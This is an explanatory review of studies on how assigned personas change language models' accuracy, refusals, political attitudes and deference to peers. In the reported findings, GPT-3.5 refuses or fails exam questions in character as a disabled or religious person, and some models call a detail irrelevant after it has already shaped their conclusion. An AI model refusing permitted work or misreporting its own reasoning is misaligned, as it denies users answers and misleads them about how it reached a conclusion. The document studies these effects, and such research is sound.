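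A physically disabled religious persona scored higher than a persona with only one of those identities. If the model had simply added the supposed limits of one identity to those of the other, the combined persona should have scored lower. Gupta and colleagues suggest that on many questions only one of the two identities leads the model to fail, and the other makes that failure less likely.

### Did the prompt ask for worse answers?

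One possible explanation is that GPT-3.5 was following instructions. The first of the three wordings includes the instruction that the model's responses "should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". Most people don't know the oxidation states of transition metals, so a model that accurately imitates a typical person should get some chemistry questions wrong. Consistent with this, the "Average Human" persona scored lower than the "Human" one.

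The other two wordings don't mention knowledge or abilities. One tells the model to adopt an identity and answer "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity". The other tells it to take a role and stay true to the "characteristics and attributes" of that role. If the first wording had caused the losses, they should have mostly disappeared under these two.

They didn't. Gupta and colleagues used only the "take the role" wording when they tested ways to reduce the bias, and the scores from before they added any remedy show what it does on its own:

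| Comparison and subject | Loss, average of three wordings | Loss, "take the role" only |
|---|---|---|
| Atheist to religious, college physics | 56.4% | 57.7% |
| Atheist to religious, high school chemistry | 55.8% | 56.3% |
| Able-bodied to disabled, world history | 62.5% | 70.6% |
| Able-bodied to disabled, college mathematics | 53.3% | 37.5% |
| Able-bodied to disabled, college physics | 48.5% | 26.1% |

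Mentioning abilities in the prompt made little difference for religion, but for disability the wording affected the losses in mathematics and physics, which were large either way. One of the three wordings raised the disabled persona's average loss from 40 to 53 percent.

The reply is also weak because the able-bodied and disabled personas came with identical instructions, so a request to imitate a person's abilities can't by itself explain why the disabled one did worse on history questions. The prompt told the model to respect the persona's limits but didn't list them, so the limits came from the model. Still, all three wordings strongly push the model to stay in character. Gupta and colleagues tested a plain "You are" followed by the persona in a preliminary check, but not in the main experiments, so their results may overstate the effect of a one-line label.

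### From GPT-3.5 to newer models

Gupta and colleagues also found the first sign that the losses might shrink when they tested three more models with 12 of the personas, using only the "adopt the identity" wording and a single run. GPT-4-Turbo's overall accuracy differed significantly from the Human persona's for five of the 12 (42 percent), and the differences were small. Llama 2 70B did significantly worse with 10 of the 12. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 did worse with all 12, although the researchers also report that its Caucasian persona could outperform the Human persona. These shares count personas with a loss over all the questions together, while the 80 percent for the June version counts personas with a loss on at least one question set, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

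Refusals have since become rare in some model families. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, gave 15 demographic personas to 16 small and medium-sized open models. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is and how offensive it is. These are the shares of refusals with a persona:

| Model | Does one sentence follow from another? | How offensive is this text? |
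|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 12.56% | 87.36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.06% | 23.45% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0.10% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 0.15% | 17.27% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.08% | 0.19% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.05% | 13.18% |

On the logical task, which is the closest of the three to an exam question, refusals nearly disappeared after Llama 2. On the offensiveness task, they fell in newer Llama and Qwen models but rose in Gemma 2. Personas added only 12.38 percentage points to the refusal rate of Llama 2 13B, which would have been about 75 percent without them, but they caused nearly all of Gemma 2 9B's refusals. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated the effect of personas, and that the choice of model and task matters more.

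Their results also point to a different cause from the one in GPT-3.5. The Black persona drew the most refusals, but the white persona came second, well ahead of the man and woman personas. Any mention of race next to an offensive text probably made the models cautious, since a belief that white people are bad at judging offensive language is an unlikely explanation. The method may also have missed refusals that opened in character, as GPT-3.5's typical abstention did with "As a religious person", because it counted only responses that open with phrases such as "I cannot" or "as an AI".

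Unflagged errors can remain even when refusals disappear, and the evidence on accuracy is more mixed. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks and found that names, such as Gustavo or Yumi, and favorite colors could lower accuracy by almost 30 percentage points, although these details were irrelevant to the tasks and weren't demographic labels. The measure takes the worst result among a group of such personas, so a typical persona would cause a smaller drop. But if a favorite color, which carries no stereotype about mathematics, can lower a score, then a lower score with a religious persona isn't proof of prejudice against religious people unless the researchers also test meaningless identities.

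Which persona does worst may depend on details of the prompt too. Guerra-Solano and Li (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, ran 41 personas on small Llama and Qwen models in 48 settings, combining four persona wordings, four ways of asking the question and three levels of randomness. One of their measures is

instability = 1 − (questions answered correctly in every setting) / (questions answered correctly in at least one)

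averaged over the personas. For their largest model, Qwen 2.5 14B, it was 53 percent. In other words, of the questions that the model got right in some setting, it got more than half wrong in another. With 48 settings, a single slip is enough to count against a question, so this is a severe test. The same model's overall accuracy changed by only 1.6 points on average between two settings. Larger models were generally more stable, but the best and worst personas for a task changed from one setting to another. Variation of this size can't explain away a loss of 35 percent. It does make it risky to rank groups by small differences measured with a single prompt.

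On at least one task, a demographic identity hardly affects newer models. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B and other models on labeling hate speech, and the best demographic personas scored within about 1.5 points of the baseline. In one comparison, Qwen3-32B scored 75.5 percent with its best persona and 76.6 percent with no identity. Even a well-chosen identity didn't help much, but these figures leave out the worst personas, where any harm from stereotypes would appear.

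Letting a model reason before it answers might also reduce the problem. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that turning on reasoning cut the average bias score of GPT models from 0.413 to 0.130. The score of Claude models fell more, by 0.408, while Gemini and Llama models showed no significant change. These scores measure stereotyped associations, such as between race and guilt, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a reasoning model would make more arithmetic errors when assigned the identity of a disabled person.

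### Agents that play cards and run errands

Agents have more chances to go wrong than a model answering a single question, because one bad step can spoil the rest of a task. Cao, Sun and Yue (2026), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, assigned demographic identities to agents running on GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B. The agents carried out household tasks in a simulated home, shopped online, gave commands to a computer, queried a database and played a card game. The biggest changes came in the card game:

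| Assigned identity | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 71.2 | 61.7 |
| Black | 70.9 | 65.6 | 45.8 |
| White | 66.7 | 77.0 | 37.9 |
| Asian | 67.0 | 47.8 | 57.9 |
| From Africa | 70.6 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| From Europe | 70.1 | 58.7 | 52.0 |
| From America | 59.1 | 59.4 | 49.6 |

DeepSeek-V3 lost 26.2 points, more than a third of its score, when prompted to answer as a person from Africa. Scores fell in 17 of the 18 cases, whichever group the prompt named. The lowest score came with "from America" for GPT-4o-mini, "from Africa" for DeepSeek-V3 and "White" for Qwen3. The table therefore gives little support to Cao and colleagues' view that the results reflect human stereotypes.

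A simpler explanation is that the persona prompt itself interfered with the card game. The prompt was a short exchange in which the user assigns the identity and the assistant cheerfully agrees to help, and the baseline omitted it entirely. A "Human" persona like the one in the GPT-3.5 experiments would have shown how much of the loss in accuracy came from the identity. The differences between identities in DeepSeek-V3 (45 to 77) are large enough that the group might well matter, but the researchers report no significance tests, so some of the spread could be due to chance.

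Scores on other tasks changed less, and some improved. DeepSeek-V3 completed 86 percent of the household tasks with no identity and 90 or 92 percent with five of the six racial and geographic identities. GPT-4o-mini did worse on household tasks as a man and better as a woman, which Cao and colleagues link to stereotypes about domestic skills. But the household scores differ by multiples of two percentage points, which suggests there were only 50 tasks. If so, the model failed only three more tasks as a man than with no identity. Scores on the database and computer command tasks mostly stayed within a few points of the baseline.

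The large accuracy losses found in 2023 seem to have shrunk on exam-style questions and simple classification, at least in the better models. The card game shows that an identity prompt can still seriously hurt performance in a longer task, though it's unclear how much of that effect depends on the group.

An assigned identity can also change what an agent does when there is no right answer. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), people found 506 cases, some as ordinary as ordering lunch, in which agents running on GPT-5.4 chose differently depending on their demographic persona. Across 20 cases that involved choosing between formal and informal communication channels, Native American and Pacific Islander personas chose the formal channel 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 57.4 percent for White, Black and Asian personas. That difference was only just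 significant (p = 0.041), but the broader pattern is better supported, since two other models put the groups in the same order in more than 92 percent of the 306 cases checked. In almost half the scenarios, all 20 personas in at least one group made the same choice, which 20 real people from the same group would rarely do. A model can evidently still stereotype groups even after personas stop lowering its exam scores.

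### Race, gender and hostility in murder cases

*Can We Entrust Justice to AI?* (Lee, Kang and Shin, 2026) found that models analyzing murder mysteries reacted more to who disliked whom than to race or gender. The researchers wrote neutral mysteries, added details about gender, race or relationships, and checked whether the models' reasoning changed. They call these details personas, but the details were part of the case. The model itself wasn't assigned an identity, so the study doesn't measure the effect of assigning one.

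The models' reasoning was fairly steady across race and gender, but hostile relationships disturbed it much more. Lee and colleagues argue that developers have concentrated on bias about identity and neglected bias about relationships. That may be so, but an investigator should consider a suspect's hatred of the victim as a possible motive, so some of what the researchers count as contamination could be sensible reasoning.

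The other main finding is that the models often called a detail irrelevant to the case when it had already influenced their conclusion. This is harder to excuse, and it resembles GPT-3.5's behavior with the disabled persona. Even when a model named the right culprit, the added details had often changed its reasoning. The largest model was the most stable, but several small models did better than much larger ones.

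## How models given an identity compare with real members of the group

Most of the shifts described so far come from comparing a model's responses with and without an assigned identity. These comparisons show that GPT-4o moves toward Republican positions when told it is a Republican, but not whether its positions then match those of real Republicans. A persona might reproduce what members of a group think or what other people believe they think, and telling the two apart requires data from real people.

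### The case for fidelity

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) argue that assigned identities can reproduce real groups. They define algorithmic fidelity as how closely the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model's output match those in real subgroups. They propose four criteria for it but set no numerical thresholds. Readers should be unable to tell the model's responses from human ones, and they should be able to infer the assigned background from a response. Each response should also follow naturally from that background, and the output as a whole should show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behavior as human data.

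They tested GPT-3, a base model from 2020. Its training text overrepresents some kinds of people, so asking it how Americans vote would give a skewed answer. Argyle and colleagues instead took the backgrounds of real survey respondents and wrote each one in the first person ("Politically, I am a strong Republican"). If B is a background and V is a vote, they estimated

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B)

where P(B), the share of people with each background, comes from a representative survey and P(V | B) comes from the model. The survey corrects the mix of people, but the estimate still depends on how well the model represents each kind of person.

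In the first test, the researchers gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of people who had listed four words to describe each party's supporters, and had it do the same task. As one strong Republican, it described Democrats as liberal, socialist, communist and atheist. As one strong Democrat, it described Republicans as ignorant, racist, misogynist and homophobic. The researchers then had 2,873 people judge 7,675 lists without telling them which were GPT-3's. The judges rated 39.8 percent of the human lists and 41.0 percent of GPT-3's as extreme, so by this measure GPT-3 was about as harsh as real partisans. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1 percent of the human lists and 52.8 percent of GPT-3's, which suggests that GPT-3 wasn't writing caricatures, since those should have made its party easier to guess.

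The second test compared votes. The table shows how often GPT-3 favored the same presidential candidate as the matching real person.

| Group | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Weak partisans | 74% | 74% | 82% |
| Independents | 59% | 62% | 53% |

These results are less impressive than they look because the backgrounds included party and ideology. A model can do well on the second row just by predicting that strong Republicans vote Republican. For independents, whose party doesn't indicate how they will vote, GPT-3 did little better than chance. Argyle and colleagues reasonably reply that independents are hard for anyone to predict. A choice between two candidates also doesn't measure how much a voter dislikes the other side.

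A third test measured how strongly the answers to 12 survey questions were associated with one another, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average difference between the associations in GPT-3's data and those in the human data was only −0.026. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in that average, but the researchers report that GPT-3 generally reproduced both the strong and the weak associations found in the human data.

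### ChatGPT and 7,530 survey respondents

A more demanding test compares how warmly models and real people rate each group. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) the demographics, party, ideology and political interest of 7,530 real respondents to the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Study. ChatGPT answered 30 times per profile, rating 16 groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The researchers could compare its ratings of 11 groups with the respondents' own.

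Over the whole sample, ChatGPT's average ratings were close to the human ones. But when the researchers separated respondents by party and race, its ratings of the parties, liberals and conservatives were often off by 10 to 20 points. ChatGPT's simulated Democrats rated liberals higher and conservatives lower than real Democrats did, and its simulated Republicans were also too extreme. Errors like these partly cancel when both parties are averaged together, which is why the overall averages were close.

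The study also measured how much warmer partisans were toward their own party than toward the other. A table on sample sizes implies that this gap averaged 55.2 points for real partisans and 59.9 for the partisans ChatGPT simulated, which is a fairly small exaggeration. The loss of variety was much larger, with the standard deviation of the gap falling from 31.4 points among real partisans to 16.1 among ChatGPT's. If both sets of gaps followed a bell curve, which is only roughly true, about one real partisan in eight would be lukewarm, with a gap below 20 points, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of ChatGPT's.

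Relying on ChatGPT's figures can mislead researchers. A researcher using them would conclude that 16 people were enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change in the gap since 2012, when the real figures show that the study would need 129.

ChatGPT also got many relationships between traits and attitudes wrong. Bisbee and colleagues used regression to estimate how each characteristic was related to the ratings, holding the others constant. 48 percent of the estimates based on ChatGPT's ratings differed significantly from those based on human ratings, and about a third of those that differed had the opposite sign. Removing the demographic details from the profiles hardly changed the size of ChatGPT's errors, so its ratings depended mainly on the political details.

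Older Americans tend to be colder toward the Democratic Party. The paper's online appendix, *Supporting Information for Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024), shows that this difference disappeared in the real survey after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and other traits, but remained in ChatGPT's data. ChatGPT already had each person's party and ideology, but it apparently applied the stereotype about older people as well.

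### Too warm toward one side or too cold toward the other

An early analysis by Bisbee and colleagues found that ChatGPT exaggerated antipathy between the parties by a factor of about 6.5. They later moved this finding to the appendix because new runs gave less consistent results. They also point out that such ratios are unstable because the denominator, the gap in human ratings, can be close to zero. If a real person rates two groups one point apart and the model rates them ten points apart, the ratio is 10 but the error is only nine points.

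The word "antipathy" was also misleading, because part of what looked like exaggerated hostility between the parties was exaggerated favoritism. In that first run, ChatGPT's simulated partisans rated their own party more warmly than human partisans did, but their ratings of the opposing party were close to the human ones. When the groups were liberals and conservatives, the simulated ratings were too warm toward their own side and too cold toward the other.

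A reviewer suggested that the exaggeration might come from the pronoun in the prompt. People tend to think the other side holds more extreme views than it does, so "You are a Republican" might lead ChatGPT to give an outsider's picture of one. When Bisbee and colleagues changed the profiles to "I am", the exaggeration shrank and the extra coldness toward the opposing ideological group disappeared. This supports the idea that the hostility came from an outsider's picture of the assigned group, but the pronoun may not be the cause. The "I am" prompt printed in the appendix also lacks the original's instruction to answer "from this person's perspective", and the appendix gives two dates for the run, one before and one after an update that made ChatGPT's ratings milder. The new prompt also made the ratings less accurate for nearly every group.

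These results were unstable across the update. When the researchers ran the same prompt in April and July 2023, the coldest ratings were higher in July, and within each party the ratings from the two runs were almost uncorrelated. GPT-4 did not clearly match the human ratings better than GPT-3.5 did. The slope of GPT-4's ratings against the human ones was 0.58, compared with 0.63 for GPT-3.5 and 1 for a perfect match.

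### Members and outsiders

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) collected what outsiders think a group's members would say, which none of the comparisons above includes. They recruited 3,200 people and covered 16 American identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as members of their own group, and others as they imagined a member of a different group would. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Wizard Vicuna 7B, all from 2023, answered the same questions when told to speak from the perspective of each group.

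The researchers collected 100 free-text answers for each group from each source and turned every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each answer from a model, they found the closest answer by a real member and the closest imitation by an outsider. If the imitations were closer on average, the model sounded more like an outsider. They also used five other measures of similarity, for a total of 24 comparisons per question across the four models.

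When asked what it is like to belong to the group, the models answered significantly more like outsiders than like members in 23 of 24 comparisons for a White person, 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. On two political questions, they were closer to outsiders in 32 of 48 comparisons for a non-binary person and in 26 or 27 each for a woman, a member of Generation Z and a person with impaired vision, but in only 15 for a White person. The difference disappeared on tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive.

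So models don't give an outsider's picture of every group or on every topic. The evidence is also weaker than the counts suggest, because the six measures all use the same answers, and the counts show how consistently the models resembled outsiders but not how strongly. Still, some individual answers leave little doubt that the model was giving an outsider's picture. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned not being able to see images of crowds at the border, but few blind people would think their eyesight was what mattered about immigration policy.

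Wang and colleagues suggest that the problem is worst for groups that outsiders mention more often than members do. White Americans rarely mention their own race, and other people write a great deal about non-binary and blind people. The researchers didn't measure who writes about each group, but another of their experiments fits the explanation. When they replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, the answers for Black men and women usually moved closer to those of real members. Names are more likely than group labels to appear with text written by the people they refer to.

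The loss of variety was much more general, with all four models giving less varied answers than real members on every question and nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, the GPT models tended to use only three in 100 responses. When given a non-binary identity, the models kept describing how others ignored their pronouns, whereas real participants also wrote about using several sets of pronouns or disagreeing over who counts as non-binary. Even when the researchers raised the randomness setting until GPT-4 wrote nonsense, its answers varied less in meaning than people's did.

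Wang and colleagues blame the training objective, which they say rewards a model for producing the most likely text. That isn't quite right. Developers train language models to minimize cross-entropy,

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

where p(x) is how often a continuation occurs in the training text and q(x) is the probability that the model gives it. This quantity is lowest when q equals p, so a perfectly trained model would give a minority view its actual share of the text. A more likely cause is instruction tuning, which Wang and colleagues also suspect in the GPT models. This could help explain why Argyle and colleagues, who used a base model, found more human-like answers. Minority views may also be rare in text that names the group.

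### Newer models and fuller profiles

Wang and colleagues predict that newer models trained in the same way will have the same problems. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) provides a recent check for political parties. Its main results come from GPT-4o-mini, and it reports similar ones from GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Mistral Small 3.2. These are all small, cheap models, so the best current systems could behave differently.

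Michailidis and colleagues also built profiles from the 2020 election survey, but added a list of what each person loved and hated. If a respondent had rated a person or group at 10 or below, the prompt said "You hate" them, and if the rating was 90 or above, it said "You love" them. With these statements, the gap between the model's ratings of the two parties was 15 points larger than in the survey. Without them, the gap matched the survey. This agrees with Bisbee and colleagues, whose profiles had no such statements and produced a gap only about 5 points too large. When Michailidis and colleagues also removed the person's party and past vote, the gap was smaller than in the survey.

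Oddly, adding true information made the profiles less accurate. Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the cause is salience, or how much something is on a person's mind. A survey asks for a rating of every group, including ones the respondent seldom thinks about. Once that rating becomes a sentence in a prompt, the model treats it as an instruction that always applies.

Agents could give accurate party ratings on average and still caricature partisans in other answers. With the full profiles, every Democratic agent called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican agent said the same of Democrats. Removing the love and hate statements had corrected the party ratings, but it had almost no effect on these judgments. They softened only when the researchers removed the party label. The survey has no matching questions, so the size of the error is unknown, but real partisans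 are very unlikely to be unanimous.

The researchers then put 500 of these agents on a simulated social network. With full profiles, they formed almost no links across party lines. In real Twitter data, 33 percent of liberals followed conservatives and 20 percent of conservatives followed liberals. Those users were probably more partisan than average, since the sample consisted of people who followed politicians. Removing the love and hate statements and the party label brought the simulation much closer to these rates. But no version of the profile matched both the party ratings and the real networks, so a researcher who checked only one could easily mistake a bad profile for a valid one.

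Other recent comparisons also find poor matches between models and real people. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* used questions gathered in December 2025 and reports that simulated answers failed to reproduce those of 2,000 American adults on both political and non-political topics. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits from that result. *Before You Poll with LLMs*, which does not come from a company that sells surveys, found that GPT-5.1 and Gemini were wrong about real partisans in different ways, as described earlier.

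### How much of the hostility belongs to real partisans

Real partisans are also cold toward the other party. Their average gap is 55 points and ChatGPT's is 60, so ChatGPT's coldness when assigned a party largely matches how voters feel. The excess and the near-unanimity still need explaining. The earlier findings on out-group bias and hostile sentences should be read with care because they mostly measured change from a model's own baseline, and a large change can bring a model closer to real Republicans or carry it past them.

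When a persona is more hostile than real partisans, the model may have learned the exaggeration from partisans themselves rather than from outsiders, because the people who write most about politics are often the most committed. Wang and colleagues' design could separate these two explanations, but they didn't test political parties. Researchers would need to ask Democrats to answer as Republicans, and Republicans to answer as Democrats, then check whether the model's answers were closer to these imitations or to real members' answers.

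The environment would be a good topic for such a test. In the survey from *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Democrats greatly underestimated Republicans' concern for the environment, while Republicans estimated Democrats' concern almost correctly. If models learn about each party mainly from its opponents, a Republican persona should be much more hostile to environmental protection than real Republicans are, and a Democratic persona should be close to real Democrats. If models learn from each party's most vocal members, both personas should be more extreme than real party members.

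The evidence that models reflect a group's reputation rather than its real members is stronger for disability. GPT-3.5's refusals to answer exam questions as a disabled person resemble GPT-4's remarks about eyesight and immigration, and Wang and colleagues' comparisons with real people also support this explanation. There is no such comparison for the greater hostility of conservative personas in sentence completions, so it could reflect real conservatives, their reputation or the model that scored the sentences.

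Personas with the same identity vary less than real group members, and this matters even when their average is right. Among a hundred real Republicans, some feel almost as warmly toward Democrats as toward their own party, and they are the most likely to cooperate across party lines. A hundred agents labeled Republican may include none like that, so simulated groups can be more divided by party than real ones even if their average member is no more hostile.

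## Whose claims an assigned identity makes the model accept

Agents in a simulation or a working team also read one another's claims, and an assigned identity could affect which claims they accept. If an agent accepts a wrong answer because it came from an agent with a similar identity, the error can spread through the group even when no agent writes anything hostile. *Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether identity has this effect, using questions with a known right answer. The models were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, both from 2024, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025.

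### One question, two peers and a second answer

Each trial has a subject and two peers. The researchers took the subject's persona from a public collection of more than a million invented Americans. They had a language model write six one-sentence variations on it, from "completely unrelated" (a similarity of 0) to "almost same" (1.0) in steps of 0.2. A peer with a similarity of 0.6 or more counts as in-group, and one with 0.4 or less counts as out-group. The distance between the peers is the in-group peer's similarity minus the out-group peer's, which ranges from 0.2 to 1.0.

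The subject first answers a multiple-choice question alone. Two peers then each state an answer, and their answers always differ. The subject sees both answers, each next to a description of the peer who gave it, and chooses again. The peers don't give reasons. In the sample prompt, which asks for the capital of France, the similar peer says only "I believe the answer is (A) London". The prompt also tells the subject not to reason in writing before it answers.

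Lei and colleagues define two truth deviation rates, counting only subjects that had answered correctly alone:

TDR-I = P(final answer is the similar peer's, given that this peer is wrong)

TDR-O = P(final answer is the dissimilar peer's, given that this peer is wrong)

tribe coefficient = TDR-I − TDR-O

Suppose that in each of 200 trials, the subject answers correctly alone and then receives two wrong answers, one from a similar peer and one from a dissimilar peer. It keeps its own answer 130 times, switches to the similar peer's 46 times and to the dissimilar peer's 24 times. TDR-I is 46/200, or 23 percent, TDR-O is 12 percent, and the tribe coefficient is 11 points. The coefficient measures only the preference between the peers, so it would be zero if the 70 switches had split evenly, although the peers would have misled the subject just as often.

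### What the three models did

The table gives results for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, at the smallest and largest distances between the peers. The last three columns show how often the final answer was right.

| Model | Distance | Tribe coefficient, both peers wrong | Accuracy, both wrong | Accuracy, only dissimilar peer right | Accuracy, only similar peer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
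| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 4.3 | 60.5% | 71.9% | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 20.8 | 52.8% | 58.0% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 71.0% | 71.9% | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.0 | 20.3 | 61.5% | 60.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.2 | 0.0 | 29.5% | 65.2% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0 | 35.5 | 28.1% | 49.8% | 86.1% |

When the peers were about equally similar to the subject, it hardly mattered which of them was right. At the largest distance, all three models scored 26 to 36 points higher when the right answer came from the similar peer. DeepSeek-V3 gained nothing from a dissimilar peer who was right. Lei and colleagues' description of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 as largely ignoring such peers is fair at that distance, but GPT-4o gained 11 points from them at the smallest distance. Qwen3-8B gained a lot at both distances.

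On five other sets of questions, the tribe coefficient at the largest distance was also positive for every model. It ranged from 10.0 for GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, to 48.5 for Qwen3-8B on a set of reasoning puzzles. But at distances of 0.2 and 0.4, a third of the coefficients were zero or negative. Apparently, the difference between the peers has to be fairly clear before a model prefers one of them.

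In a second experiment, the subject heard from only one peer, either similar or dissimilar to it, who gave the same wrong answer in both cases. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 38.3 percent of the time from a similar peer and 30.8 percent from a dissimilar one. The rates were 34.6 and 29.2 percent for DeepSeek-V3, and 75.5 and 72.6 percent for Qwen3-8B. Across all the question sets, the difference ranged from 2 to 12 percentage points. So Qwen3-8B usually adopts a lone peer's answer whoever the peer is, and the persona matters mainly when two peers disagree and the model has to pick one.

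In a third experiment, the researchers hid the peers' personas, and the tribe coefficient fell close to zero. This was bound to happen, because the peers were labeled "Anonymous Agent 1" and "Anonymous Agent 2" in shuffled order, so the subject could not tell which one was similar to it. The result confirms that the descriptions cause the preference, but it can't show why.

The published figures don't quite match the definitions. On MMLU-Pro, one similar peer raised GPT-4o's error rate by 20.1 points, yet GPT-4o adopted that peer's wrong answer 38.3 percent of the time. If every subject had been right at first, each adoption would have been a new error, and the error rate would have risen by at least 38.3 points. The figures must therefore include subjects that were already wrong, some of which only switched from one wrong answer to another. The gap between similar and dissimilar peers remains,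 but "truth deviation" is a misleading name for part of it. Some samples are also tiny. GPT-4o's coefficient of 43.5 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, appears to be based on 23 trials.

### Harder questions and larger groups

GPT-4o preferred the similar peer more strongly on subjects it was worse at. Across the 57 subjects in MMLU, its accuracy when answering alone had a correlation of −0.70 with its tribe coefficient, so accuracy accounts for about half of the variation in the coefficient between subjects. Lei and colleagues compare this to people using mental shortcuts when a task is too demanding, and they find it troubling that the bias is strongest where careful reasoning matters most.

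Part of the correlation is probably arithmetic. If GPT-4o changes its answer in only 5 percent of trials on an easy subject, its tribe coefficient can't exceed 5 points, however strongly it favors similar peers. It would help to know what share of the switches went to the similar peer, because that share has the same possible range on easy and hard subjects. An agent can also reasonably rely more on others when it doesn't know the answer, but its choice of whom to rely on still needs explaining.

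The group-size test gave GPT-4o four peers, of whom one, two or three were similar to it. Either the similar peers were wrong and the dissimilar ones right, or the reverse. Lei and colleagues report that GPT-4o followed wrong answers more often when they came from similar peers, even when there was only one similar peer. If so, one similar peer can have more influence than three dissimilar ones. But they also report that as the number of similar peers grew, GPT-4o followed wrong answers from both kinds of peer more often. The rise for dissimilar peers is odd, because there were fewer of them each time, and three wrong peers ought to mislead GPT-4o more often than one.

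### Similarity as a sign of knowledge

Lei and colleagues adapted their method from Tajfel's minimal-group experiments, but in their version a peer is "in-group" only because its description resembles the subject's. Nobody tells the subject that it belongs to a group or that it shares one with the peer. Tajfel's boys, by contrast, knew which group a recipient belonged to and almost nothing else about him.

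A model can also use a description to judge who is likely to be right. In the sample prompt, the subject is a software engineer who values logical reasoning. The similar peer is a data scientist who "emphasizes analytical thinking", and the dissimilar peer is an artist who prefers intuition to technical analysis. Neither peer gives a reason, so their descriptions are the only evidence of their reliability. On a physics question, it is reasonable to side with the data scientist.

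This can't be the whole explanation if the subjects are as varied as the collection they came from. When the subject is an artist, the similar peer is probably an artist too, and the dissimilar one may be the engineer. A model that chose peers only by their knowledge would prefer the dissimilar peer on technical questions, which would partly offset the cases where the similar peer knows more. Lei and colleagues could test this by separating trials by whether the subject's occupation suits the question, but they report only averages over all subjects.

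The model may also just be playing the role, since the prompt asks it to answer as a particular character. If someone almost identical to that character believes the answer is A, then A is a good guess at what the character would say. This would explain why the preference grows steadily with similarity, even if the model feels no loyalty and makes no judgment about expertise. An instruction to disregard similarity, one of three remedies the researchers tried, weakened the preference, but that would be expected under any of these explanations.

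Lei and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on judgments without a certain answer, in which each peer offers new information that supports or undermines a hypothesis. GPT-4o endorsed the hypothesis more strongly when the supporting information came from the similar peer. They conclude that the preference can't be a rational response to uncertainty, but this doesn't follow, because some people are better sources than others even on uncertain questions.

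### Named groups instead of similar descriptions

Gender and race are better tests of group loyalty, because neither indicates who knows more chemistry. Li, Liu and Feng (2025), in *From Single to Societal*, tested both with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They assigned two agents a gender or a race, told each the other's identity, and gave them opposing positions prepared in advance. After one exchange, they counted how often an agent adopted its partner's position. One task used GPQA science questions, with one agent given the right answer and the other a wrong one. The other task used 854 claims about political, ethical and social issues.

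The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often agents conformed to a partner with the same identity than to partners in general. These differences were calculated from the published averages.

| Model | Science, same gender | Science, same race | Social issues, same gender | Social issues, same race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.4 | +1.9 | +3.7 | +5.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +0.2 | −2.5 | +5.3 | +12.3 |
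| DeepSeek-V3 | +2.2 | +5.7 | +7.5 | +3.3 |

On the science questions in the gender and race study, a shared identity made little difference in most cases. Lei and colleagues found a larger effect from similar descriptions, using the same benchmark and two of the same models. GPT-4o adopted a single peer's wrong answer 11.6 points more often when the peer was similar, and DeepSeek-V3 did so 10.1 points more often. The experiments also differ in that agents in the gender and race study saw each other's reasoning and could switch from a wrong answer to a right one. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the effect in *Truth or Tribe* depends on what the descriptions say about a person, not just on having something in common.

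On social issues, agents did favor their own group, in all three models and for both gender and race. Shared identity is more relevant to these issues because people of the same race or gender tend to share some political views, so a model playing a Black woman may reasonably treat another Black woman's opinion as a guide to its own. That explanation is weaker here than it would be for a debate about abortion or race-based policing, because Li and colleagues had removed claims that explicitly mention gender or race.

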